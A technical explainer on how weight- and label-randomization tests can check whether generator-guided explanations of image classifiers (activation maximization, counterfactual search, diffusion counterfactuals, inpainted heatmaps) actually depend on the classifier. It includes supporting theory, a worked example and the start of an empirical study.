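# Weight and label randomization tests for explanations made with generative models

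## How generative models are used to explain classifiers, and what a randomization test checks

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "candle", "school bus" or "tabby cat". The scores depend on millions of weights set during training, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a picture got a particular score. Explanation methods try to show the reason visually. Many produce a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which colours the pixels of a photograph by how much they contributed to the score. Others generate a new picture that makes the classifier respond strongly to a class, or alter a photograph until the classifier moves it to another class.

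Some of these methods use a second network, a generative model trained to produce realistic images. The common kinds are generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders and diffusion models, but an inpainter, which fills a hole in a photograph with plausible content, also counts. The network under study is the *target classifier*, and the image-producing network is the *generator*. A method produces a *generator-guided explanation* by steering the generator's output, or filling in part of an image with it, and measuring the target classifier's response.

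Researchers brought in generators because a search over raw pixels can raise a classifier's score for a class without producing an image that looks like that class. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from random pixels and repeatedly change them to raise the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, a variant of the AlexNet classifier. CaffeNet classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees high-frequency noise. If the search starts from a real photograph of a school bus, the network can classify the altered image as an ostrich even though it still looks like a school bus. A generator confines the search to images that look real.

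Using a generator also makes the explanation ambiguous. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) argue that if an image synthesized to excite a classifier's "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers on lawns may draw grass under a mower whether or not the unit responds to grass. This tendency to produce some images over others is the generator's *learned prior*. The 2019 survey acknowledges that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the picture comes from the prior, the network under study, or both.

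*Plausibility* is how much an explanation looks like real data of the class it is meant to show, and a reader can judge it by eye. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation reflects what the target classifier computes or has learned, which a reader cannot determine just by looking at the picture. In a randomization test of faithfulness, the researcher replaces the target classifier with one that has random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, keeps the rest of the procedure the same, and checks whether the explanation changes.

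### Four uses of a generator

Activation maximization looks for the image that makes a chosen unit of the target classifier respond most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues ran this search through a generator. Write $\Phi_h(x)$ for the response of unit $h$ to an image $x$, and $G(z)$ for the image that the generator draws from a code $z$, which is a list of numbers. Their method seeks

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; \big( \Phi_h(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \big).$$

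The generator turns a starting code into an image, and the target classifier turns the image into a response. The gradient of that response, backpropagated through the classifier and then the generator, gives the direction in which to change each number in the code. The search repeats these steps many times, changing only the code and keeping the weights of both networks fixed. The second term penalizes large codes, and a small weight of $\lambda = 0.005$ worked best. The researchers also clipped each number in the code to the range that real images typically produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

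The generator's developers had trained it to invert CaffeNet, that is, to rebuild a photograph from the 4,096 numbers that one of CaffeNet's late layers computes for it. The training rewarded the generator for matching the original pixels, for matching the original's features in a comparison network (CaffeNet again), and for fooling a discriminator, a network trained to tell synthetic images from real ones. CaffeNet was also the default target of the explanations. This matters for any later test because the generator already contained a good deal of information about the trained classifier before anyone used it to explain that classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report that image quality was best when the target was CaffeNet itself and lower for two other architectures, GoogLeNet and ResNet, although they also suggest that depth might impair the gradients. They chose their settings by random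 search and kept those that gave the highest-quality images, which means they selected for plausibility. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its picture was. They knew that plausible images might not reflect what a classifier had learned, and tested this by training classifiers on scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs.

One case in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the target network can steer the generator toward images one would not expect. They generated images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then erased the bird by hand from a real photograph and ran the captioner on it, and the caption still mentioned a bird. This check, which did not use the generator, confirmed the flaw that the synthetic images had pointed to. It is a single example,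 found by people looking for interesting ones, but most generated explanations lack this kind of corroboration.

Counterfactual search starts from an actual input instead of from scratch. A *counterfactual image* is a changed version of an input that the target classifier assigns to a chosen other class. The idea is not specific to images, and an influential version of it concerns loans. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, wanted to tell a person whom a model has turned down what smallest realistic change would turn the decision around. For an input $x^*$, a classifier $f$ and a distance $c$, they look for the nearest $x'$ with $f(x') = 1$, on the condition that $x'$ is reasonably likely under the distribution of real data. Since nobody can write that distribution down, they let a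 generator stand in for it and minimize

$$\ell\big(f(G(z)),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x^*, G(z)\big)$$

over codes $z$. The first term is the loss for failing to reach the desired class, and the second keeps the result close to the original. Their algorithm, REVISE, uses a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder $F$ that turns an input into a code and a decoder $G$ that turns the code back into an input. The search begins at $z_0 = F(x^*)$ and takes gradient steps in the space of codes until the decision flips. *Clarity* (2022) restates the same loss for images, and describes the results as generally better and less noisy than those of a pixel-level search, though still not always realistic.

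In their credit experiment, Joshi and colleagues list the changes that REVISE proposed for one client whom the model expected to default, first under a linear classifier and then under a small neural network. Both versions cut the months overdue from 12 to about one or less, but the client's highest recent bill rose from 2,240 to 3,461 under the linear classifier and fell to 1,549 under the neural network. The difference in the bill must involve the classifier or the settings used with it. The shared cut in months overdue could reflect either something both classifiers learned or what the generator learned about which customers are realistic, and the table doesn't show which. The generator also didn't guarantee plausible results. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the neural-network version gave the client a highest bill over six months that was lower than the most recent bill.

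Diffusion models replace the search over codes with a gradual removal of noise. In training, a fixed schedule adds a little random noise to a photograph at each of $T$ steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to run the steps backwards. Each backward step draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ the network computes from the current image $x_t$. *Guidance* shifts the mean by the classifier's gradient:

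$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + s\, \Sigma_\theta(x_t, t)\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t).$$

Here $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted class $y$, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The covariance multiplies the gradient, so the classifier has the most effect where the diffusion model's prediction of the next image is most uncertain. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used classifier guidance to make better images, trading diversity for fidelity, and did not aim to explain the classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that the same procedure can be read as a gradient-based attack on the classifier, so a high final class score is weak evidence that the image shows the class.

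*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods, DVCE and DiME, that use guidance to generate counterfactual explanations. To stay close to the original photograph, both add noise to it only up to the halfway point, $x_{T/2}$, and denoise from there, which preserves the rough layout but lets the detail change. An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient at $x_t$ is unreliable. Both methods therefore give it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image instead. Because the gradients of most classifiers are noisy, DVCE also takes the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, and projects it onto a cone of 30 degrees around the target classifier's gradient. The resulting image depends on three trained networks, the diffusion model and the two classifiers,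 although it is meant to explain only the target classifier.

Inpainting puts the generator to work behind a heatmap. A common way to measure how much a region matters is to remove it and see how far the class probability drops, and the trouble lies in the word "remove". Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the altered image as

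$$\bar x = x \odot (1 - m) + f \odot m,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the filler. The importance of pixel $i$ is $A_i = s(x) - s(\bar x^{\,i})$, the class probability before removal minus the probability after it (this $s$ is the classifier's output, not the guidance strength above). The traditional filler is grey. In one of their examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowers the "freight car" probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out chunks of the background, with the car still there, lowers it to 0.003. It is hard to believe that the background matters more than the car. More likely the classifier is reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data.

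They fix this by setting $f = G(m, x)$, so that an inpainter fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. They apply it to three existing methods. The first slides a square patch across the image, the second, LIME, blanks out random sets of segments and fits weights to the resulting scores, and the third grows a mask until the class probability falls to chance. An earlier method, FIDO, from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), also measures the classifier's confidence on images that a generative model has filled in. The generator still influences the patch and LIME versions, but less visibly than in the other three uses, because no gradient passes from the classifier to the inpainter. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of such heatmaps, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish replacing missing features with a fixed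 reference from averaging the prediction over plausible values for them, given the features that remain. Grey filler does the first, while an inpainter gives a rough, one-sample estimate of the second, limited by the quality of its learned prior.

### The two tests and their logic

The tests come from work on heatmaps made without a generative model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that an edge detector, an image filter that uses no training data and no classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some popular saliency maps. The edges of a bird often coincide with what a person thinks should matter for "bird", so the viewer reads the outline as an explanation. To distinguish maps that explain the classifier from maps that only trace edges, they adapted randomization tests from statistics, which compare a natural experiment with a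 copy in which the link under study is broken at random.

Their *weight randomization test* compares the explanation of a trained classifier with the explanation of the same architecture after some or all of its weights have become random. It comes in three forms:

- Full randomization re-initializes every weight at once.
- Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, producing a new map after each step. On Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps.
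- Single-layer randomization scrambles one layer and leaves the others as training left them, which isolates how far the map depends on that layer.

Full randomization gives the clearest result. The other two forms help locate a failure, since a map that stays the same when the top layers are randomized cannot depend on the weights that turn features into class scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, mentions a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

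In the *label randomization test*, researchers shuffle the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 3, and train a fresh network of the same architecture on the shuffled data. Adebayo and colleagues did this with MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), and trained each network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled training labels right. The networks could only do this by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared each network's explanations with those of a properly trained network on the same test images. They point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it did not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

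Weight randomization removes everything the network has learned, but the architecture still affects the explanations. The authors show that even a single random convolutional filter followed by a sum gives gradient maps that pick out edges, because of how convolution works. Label randomization produces a network that has learned a great deal, but nothing general about classes. An explanation method could therefore give different explanations when the weights are randomized, but the same ones when the network is trained on shuffled labels.

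The choice of measure for comparing two maps turned out to matter. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely the maps agree in ranking pixels by importance, and computed it both with and without the sign of the importance values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges.

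The plain gradient map and GradCAM, a coarser method based on a late layer, changed when the researchers randomized the weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change however much of the network they randomized, and neither did its combination with GradCAM. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. When the sign was included, their rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. It stayed high for absolute values, and a viewer could still make out the bird. Both methods in effect multiply the input by something that comes from the classifier, so the input remains visible even when the second factor becomes noise. The label test gave similar results. For a network trained on random labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

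*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same layer-by-layer test to a newer architecture and finds that the maps before and after randomization look more alike under Pearson correlation than under rank correlation. It then infers from low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can show. Passing shows only that the classifier's weights make some difference to the output. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the resulting static as a heatmap would pass both tests with near-zero similarity and explain nothing. Failing does rule a method out for any purpose that depends on what the classifier learned, since the method would have given the same answer without that learning. Passing is therefore necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks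 for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes that passing is even necessary, finding that the results depend on the data and that guided backpropagation passes on suitably designed tasks.

### When the explanation is an image

Adebayo and colleagues present their method as applicable to any kind of explanation. Applying it to generator-guided explanations takes some care, because they involve more than one trained network and usually some randomness in the procedure.

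The test should randomize only the target classifier. Randomizing the generator as well would turn the output into noise, and the explanation would "pass" for a reason unrelated to the classifier. The test measures how much the intact generator can do without a meaningful classifier, so it requires listing every other route by which learned information reaches the image. In DVCE, one such route is the attack-resistant classifier. In the activation maximization of Nguyen and colleagues, it is the generator's own training on CaffeNet features, which remains intact when the weights of the target CaffeNet are randomized. Some diffusion models take the class label as an input, so leopard-like content can enter through the label "leopard" regardless of the classifier's gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), for instance, pairs its guiding classifier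 with such a model. Väth and colleagues, who included an untrained network among the classifiers they studied, avoided this problem by using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels.

The starting point and the random seed have to stay the same across the comparison. A diffusion counterfactual uses random noise to blur the photograph at the start and more noise at each denoising step, so two runs with the same classifier and different seeds may produce different pictures. If a researcher compares a run under the trained classifier with a run under a random classifier and lets the seed vary, the seed alone may explain the difference between the pictures, and a method that ignores the classifier completely would pass the test. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis* sets a useful precedent, although its purpose was to make better pictures. It shows human raters pairs of images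 with the same class label and seed, one from each of two guidance methods.

The comparison needs repeating over many seeds, each held fixed within its pair, because any single seed may be unusual. It also helps to know how much the explanation of the same trained classifier varies from seed to seed, because a user who runs the method once could not detect a change smaller than that. Väth and colleagues expected some variation with other seeds but left measuring it to future work because they lacked the computing power.

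Holding the other settings fixed is correct in principle, but it can cause problems. A randomized network's gradients may be much smaller than a trained network's, so that the same guidance strength $s$ has a much weaker effect. The resulting picture then differs because the guidance was weak, rather than because it was meaningless. Shuffling trained weights, as in the variant above, or matching the size of the gradients may reduce this problem. Stopping rules cause a similar problem. The mask-growing method of Agarwal and Nguyen stops once the class probability reaches 0.001, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A random network that spreads its probability evenly meets this threshold before any pixels are removed, so its heatmap is blank.

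The last requirement is an *unguided baseline*, which is what the generator produces from the same starting point without the target classifier. A diffusion model that denoises a half-noised photograph of a cheetah is likely to produce a spotted cat even with no classifier involved. A user shown that picture as "what would make this a leopard" might find it convincing. Comparing the pictures made with the trained and randomized classifiers does not fully expose this problem. If the two pictures are nearly identical and also match the unguided picture, the classifier has no visible effect. If they are nearly identical but both differ from the unguided picture in the same way, something else is causing the change, such as the architecture or an additional network in the pipeline. If the two pictures differ from each other, the baseline shows which of them differs from the unguided picture.

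The survey by Nguyen and colleagues supplies the algebra for this, though it does not propose the baseline itself. It writes the search for an image as a repeated update,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2),$$

in which the $\epsilon_1$ term moves towards the chosen class, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves towards realistic images in general, and the last term adds random noise. Setting $\epsilon_1 = 0$ removes the classifier and leaves everything else running. In practice the baseline looks different for each of the four uses.

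| Method | What to hold fixed | Unguided baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization (Nguyen and colleagues) | Starting code | The image after the penalty on the code has acted alone; run long enough, the code shrinks to zero and every class gets the same picture |
| Counterfactual search (Joshi and colleagues) | Input and encoder | The autoencoder's reconstruction of the input, $G(F(x^*))$ |
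| Diffusion counterfactuals (Väth and colleagues) | Photograph, added noise, noise at every step | Denoising with $s = 0$ |
| Inpainted heatmaps (Agarwal and Nguyen) | Masks, or the rule that produces them | No heatmap exists without scores; a map of how much the inpainter changed each region is the nearest substitute |

An autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, so a REVISE-style counterfactual differs from the original partly because of reconstruction error. Someone who subtracts the original from the counterfactual and treats the difference as the classifier's reasons will attribute some of that error to the classifier. Subtracting the original's reconstruction instead removes the error.

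Two counterfactuals of one photograph share most of their pixels with it, so rank correlation or SSIM between them will be high whatever the classifiers did, just as the input image stays visible in gradient-times-input maps. It makes more sense to compare the changes, meaning each counterfactual minus the unguided baseline. Väth and colleagues measure closeness to the original with LPIPS, which compares the activations of image patches inside a pretrained network and tracks human perception better than pixel distances do. They also use *oracle classifiers*, other trained classifiers that check whether a counterfactual shows the target class. An oracle is useful in a randomization test because it measures class content directly. If it detects leopards as often in pictures guided by a random network as in pictures guided by the trained one, the target classifier's training was not needed to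 produce the leopards.

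## Theory: when a realistic explanation stops depending on the classifier

A generator-guided explanation has to look real, and the target classifier has to respond to it in the chosen way. If the realism requirement is strict enough, it can determine the explanation by itself, so many different classifiers end up with the same one. The classifier may also have little effect because its gradient is too weak or too erratic to change the image the generator would have produced anyway. Two theorems cover the effect of strict realism, but they concern accurate classifiers. With a random classifier, the result depends mostly on how a method scales and combines gradients.

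### One counterfactual for every accurate classifier

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted counterfactuals that resemble real members of the target class instead of adversarial noise. Their approach is to require the counterfactual to lie where the target class is common. Write $p(x, y)$ for the joint density of inputs and labels, which is high where inputs like $x$ often occur with label $y$. Let $h$ be the classifier, $\theta$ a distance and $y^c$ the target class. A *$\delta$-plausible counterfactual* of an input $x$ is then

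$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \; \theta(z, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) = y^c \;\text{ and }\; p(z, y^c) \ge \delta ,$$

where $\delta > 0$ is the lowest density that still counts as plausible.

The classifier enters only through the constraint $h(z) = y^c$. The density constraint depends on the data and the target class. If the input is a handwritten 3 and the target is 8, the density constraint alone requires a shape that people commonly write as an 8.

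The first theorem concerns classifiers with zero expected error. Such classifiers exist only if the classes do not overlap, so that a shape which can occur with the label 8 never occurs with another label. A classifier without errors must answer "8" wherever the density of 8s is above zero. Every candidate that meets the density constraint has a density of at least $\delta$, so it meets the classification constraint automatically. Dropping that constraint removes nothing from the competition, and the nearest point stays the same. All error-free classifiers therefore share one counterfactual, which a researcher could compute from the data without looking at any of them. (Strictly, a classifier with zero expected error can still be wrong at isolated points of probability zero, and the proof skips this technicality.)

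Few real classifiers are free of errors, so the second theorem makes a weaker assumption. For each class other than that of $x$, let $x_*$ be the point nearest to $x$ where the density of that class reaches $\delta$. Artelt and Hammer call a classifier *locally $\delta$-sufficient perfect* at $x$ if it labels $x$ and every such $x_*$ correctly. The $x_*$ for the target class then satisfies both constraints, and no closer point satisfies the density constraint, so $x_*$ is the counterfactual. The definition assumes nearly all of this conclusion, which is why the proof is so short, but the theorem still shows that for a given input and target class, whether the classifier has any influence depends only on how it labels $x_*$.

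The density constraint hides how classifiers differ in the empty space between classes. Suppose inputs are single numbers, class A is dense between 0 and 1, class B is dense between 3 and 4, and the input being explained is 0.5. Three classifiers switch from A to B at 1.5, 2 and 2.8. Without the constraint, their counterfactuals are these switching points. With it, all three counterfactuals are 3. A fourth classifier that switches at 3.4, and so gets part of class B wrong, gives 3.4. Under the constraint, differences between classifiers show up only when they are errors on plausible data.

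Artelt and Hammer tried this on five small data sets with two simple classifiers, a softmax regression and a decision tree. For each test sample they computed one counterfactual with the density constraint and one without, both towards the same randomly chosen class. They estimated the density with a mixture of Gaussians, approximated the mixture by its largest component, solved one convex problem per component and kept the closest result. These are the median distances from the original sample to its counterfactual:

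| Data set | No density constraint: softmax | No density constraint: tree | Density constraint: softmax | Density constraint: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.80 | 1.19 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Digits | 36.74 | 36.69 | 110.10 | 114.78 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 3.92 | 49.59 | 66.92 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 | 0.01 | 81.47 | 22.27 |
| House prices | 5.0 | 0.01 | 9.54 | 14.92 |

They suggest that on Iris and the digits both classifiers were locally $\delta$-sufficient perfect at most samples, and that on the other three sets they were not. This is an inference from the distances, but equal distances are weak evidence of equal counterfactuals, and on the digits the distances already agreed without the constraint. The sample pictures of digits are more convincing, because the two classifiers' counterfactuals differ visibly without the constraint and are more or less the same with it. They also set a demanding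 threshold, with $\delta$ equal to the median density of the target class's training samples, so a counterfactual had to be at least as typical as the median real example. A lower threshold would allow counterfactuals nearer the edge of the class, where two classifiers are more likely to disagree.

This argument does not extend to a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, because neither is accurate on new images. A classifier that assigned 1,000 labels without regard to content would give $x_*$ the target label about once in 1,000 tries. Otherwise, the search returns a different plausible point that the classifier labels $y^c$, or it finds nothing. In the number-line example, a classifier that outputs "A" everywhere has no $\delta$-plausible counterfactual for B. So a method that solved this problem exactly would usually pass both randomization tests. But it would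 still give the same picture for two error-free classifiers, even if one recognized leopards by their spots and the other by the shape of the head.

The theorems apply to generators only in part, because the density constraint includes the class label. A generator trained with labels can stand in for $p(x, y^c)$, but the unlabelled diffusion models used by DVCE and DiME, the two guidance methods from the previous section, provide only $p(x)$, the density of realistic images in general. The original photograph already satisfies a constraint on $p(x)$, so a search without the classifier would return it unchanged. The search therefore needs the classifier, but if the classes do not overlap, all error-free classifiers would still give the same answer, because they would classify the same realistic images as, for example, an 8. The second theorem no longer holds when the constraint uses only $p(x)$,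 since a classifier that is right at $x_*$ may wrongly accept a closer image of another class.

Real generators also enforce realism imperfectly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) criticizes searches such as Joshi and colleagues' REVISE for treating the space of codes as flat even though the generator makes it curved. Gradient steps in that space often leave the region of realistic data. The classifier then has more influence than the theorems allow, although some of that influence may produce uninterpretable adversarial changes.

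### Falling back on the unguided baseline

If the classifier's gradient shifts each denoising step only slightly, a guided diffusion run ends close to the unguided baseline. The same can happen with large shifts if their directions keep changing. DVCE uses a 200-step schedule and starts halfway, so it applies 100 shifts. If each has length 1, they move the image by 100 when they all point in the same direction, but by only about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ when their directions are random and independent. This rough estimate ignores what the denoiser does to the image between shifts.

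A random classifier could produce either pattern. Its weights are fixed during a run, so its gradients may be similar from one step to the next. The shifts would then add up in a direction unrelated to the target class, and the image would differ from the baseline without showing the class. Even if the random classifier's image stays close to the baseline, it will match the trained classifier's image only if that one does too. A randomization test therefore depends as much on how far the trained classifier moves the image as on what the random one does.

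The developers of DiME, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this for a trained classifier of face attributes. On a small validation set, full guidance flipped the classifier's decision for 97.9 per cent of the faces. When they removed the classifier and let the diffusion model redraw the same noised faces, 8.6 per cent flipped. They also tried a variant that takes the classifier's gradient directly on the noisy image, where it is unreliable, and this flipped 19.7 per cent. The same trained network thus lost most of its effect when its gradient became uninformative. (The variant also leaves out a scaling factor, so its steps were somewhat shorter.)

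For this classifier, guidance caused nearly all of the flips but much less of the total change in the pixels. Among successful counterfactuals, the average pixel distance from the original was 0.0430 with guidance and 0.0492 without it. This comparison is loose because the two averages cover different faces and the guided runs include terms that pull the image back towards the original. Still, adding noise to a face and redrawing it changes many pixels with or without a classifier.

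DiME multiplies the classifier's gradient by a constant without normalizing it. The constant starts at 8 and rises to 10 and then 15 if the decision has not flipped. DiME also applies a factor that depends only on the noise level. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) writes the total gradient as a weighted sum of the classifier's gradient and two gradients that keep the image close to the original. DiME can therefore have the problem of unequal gradient sizes described in the previous section, and raising the constant from 8 to 15 less than doubles the shifts.

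DVCE does normalize. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the usual shift by

$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta \, \lVert \mu_\theta \rVert \left( C_c \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} - C_d \frac{\nabla d}{\lVert \nabla d \rVert} \right),$$

where $g$ is the guiding gradient, $d$ is the distance to the original photograph, and the constants are $C_c = 0.1$ and $C_d = 0.15$. They wanted settings that work for any image and any classifier, and dividing by the length of the gradient achieves this. It also means that a random network's gradient, however small, counts for as much as a trained network's. Small gradients therefore cannot explain a fallback in DVCE, although erratic ones can. One difference in strength remains: the covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ multiplies the gradient after the normalization, so a gradient concentrated on pixels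 that the diffusion model is already sure about still moves the image less. The distance term also stays on when the classifier is gone, so DVCE's unguided baseline should keep it.

Long steps do not guarantee a visible effect, even with a trained classifier. Augustin and colleagues guided DVCE with a Swin transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier that had not been trained against adversarial attacks. In one example, the classifier became 99 per cent confident that a photograph of a ladybug showed a weevil, but the photograph hardly changed. If a random network also left the photograph almost unchanged, the two explanations would look alike, partly because of the trained classifier's gradients.

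Their remedy is the cone projection with the attack-resistant classifier, which they tried with angles between 1 and 50 degrees. At 15 degrees or less, the images often lacked features of the target class, while at 30 degrees or more, all of them had such features. The projection may be a problem for randomization tests. With a 30-degree cone, if the two classifiers' gradients are at right angles, the projected step has a component of $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$ along the target classifier's gradient and $\sin 30° = 0.5$ along the attack-resistant one's. Unrelated directions in a space with many thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so one would expect roughly these components with a random target classifier. Each step would then still push the image considerably towards the target class, because the test leaves the attack-resistant classifier intact.

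Väth and colleagues also ran their untrained network without the cone projection, which provides a partial check. Their oracle classifiers then recognized the target class in 0 to 4 per cent of the images on average. That result fits a fallback on the unguided baseline and a steady push in a meaningless direction equally well. They did not report the unguided baseline, which could have distinguished the two.

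A later method, LDCE (*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*; Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), also normalizes the classifier's gradient, but first uses the generator to select which parts to keep. The generator is a diffusion model that accepts a class label or a text prompt. The difference between its predictions with and without the label gives the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move the image to show the class. At each location of the compressed image, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle exceeds a threshold. It then rescales the remaining gradient to a fixed length.

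Farid and colleagues argue that, since the rejected parts become zero, only the target classifier and the unlabelled prediction directly influence the image. But the selection matters a great deal when the classifier is random. If the threshold is below 90 degrees, every part that survives points at least partly towards the target class as the diffusion model represents it, and the rescaling makes up for the parts that LDCE removed, so random gradients could add up to a class-specific push. The filter also affects results for trained classifiers. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in the class-label version, it lowered the share of images that reached the target class from 98.4 to 83.1 per cent but improved realism, reducing the Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) from 21.70 to 14.03.

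### A worked example with two dimensions

Normalization gives two classifiers steps of equal length, but the learned prior can still make their explanations point the same way. The following calculation illustrates this and does not model any particular method. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and realistic images vary a lot in $x_1$ and very little in $x_2$. A Gaussian centred on zero with covariance $S = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ describes them. The classifier gives the score $w \cdot x$, and the explanation is the image that maximizes

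$$w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top S^{-1} x .$$

The first term increases with the score. The second is the log density of realistic images, apart from a constant. Setting the gradient $w - S^{-1}x$ to zero gives $x = Sw$, so the prior leaves the first component of $w$ unchanged and divides the second by 100.

Suppose two classifiers have weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. The corresponding explanations are $(0.6, 0.008)$ and $(0.8, -0.006)$, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9998. The angle shrinks from 90 degrees to about 1.2 degrees. Subtracting the unguided baseline does not help, because the baseline is zero when $w = 0$. Subtraction removes a starting picture that explanations share, but in this example the prior also limits the directions in which they can depart from it.

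Flipping the sign of the second classifier changes its explanation to $(-0.8, 0.006)$ and the similarity to about $-0.9998$. The prior confines both explanations to nearly the same line, but the classifier still determines the direction along it. If we draw the second classifier's direction at random, the similarity to the first explanation is above 0.99 in absolute value about 95 per cent of the time, and it is positive about as often as negative. Averaging the signed similarity over many random classifiers therefore gives roughly zero, while averaging the absolute values gives nearly 1. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference between signed and absolute heatmaps.

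The explanation is also still an exact function of the classifier. Multiplying the second component of $(0.6, 0.008)$ by 100 recovers the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, but much of this information is in a component too small for a viewer to notice. The classifier may therefore have influenced the pictures even if they look nearly identical. Whether such pictures make an explanation unfaithful is a separate question.

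A similar result holds for generators in general. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a smooth and invertible generator, a small gradient step on the code is equivalent to a gradient step along the surface of realistic data, with an error of the order of the step size squared. By the chain rule, the step changes the image in proportion to $J J^\top$ times the gradient in image space, where the matrix $J$ describes how the image changes with each number in the code, so $J J^\top$ takes the place of $S$. According to the paper, $J$ should have low singular values in directions where real data barely vary. A singular value of 0.1 shrinks the gradient in that direction by a factor of 100, as in the example.

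How much this matters for real images depends on how many directions the generator can vary them in. The example has one wide direction, so the explanations for almost all classifiers lie along the same line. With $k$ equally wide directions, the explanations of two unrelated linear classifiers would typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.1 for $k = 100$. The effect should therefore be strongest when the generator can change an image in only a few ways, such as when it draws one narrow kind of object or when the method adds little noise to the photograph before redrawing it.

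## Guiding a diffusion model with a random classifier

Measurements are needed, in addition to calculation, to show how far a real generator's prior limits the target classifier's influence. Väth and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for diffusion models. They used an untrained network as the target classifier to guide the generation of counterfactual images. Other classifiers assigned about a fifth of these images to the target class, although the untrained network had learned nothing about any class. Most of that class content came from the adversarially robust classifier that the method uses as a helper, and apparently little came from the diffusion model.

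### The classifiers, the images and the measures

The study is a broad evaluation of diffusion-based counterfactuals, with the random network as one edge case. It compares seven target classifiers, all with the same diffusion model:

| Name in the study | Kind of network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks | 25 | 57.9% |
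| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | 62 | 63.3% |
| UnetE | Classifier trained on noisy images | 54 | Not reported |
| ConvNeXt | Recent convolutional network | 350 | 87.8% |
| SwinTFL | Swin transformer | 197 | 87.3% |
| SIMCLR | Network with self-supervised features, learned without labels | 94 | 74.2% |
| RandomNet | AlexNet with random weights | 62 | 0% |

RandomNet and AlexNet share an architecture, so comparing them amounts to a weight randomization test with every weight randomized at once. The study does not include a layer-by-layer version. It describes only one RandomNet, and another draw of random weights might give somewhat different figures.

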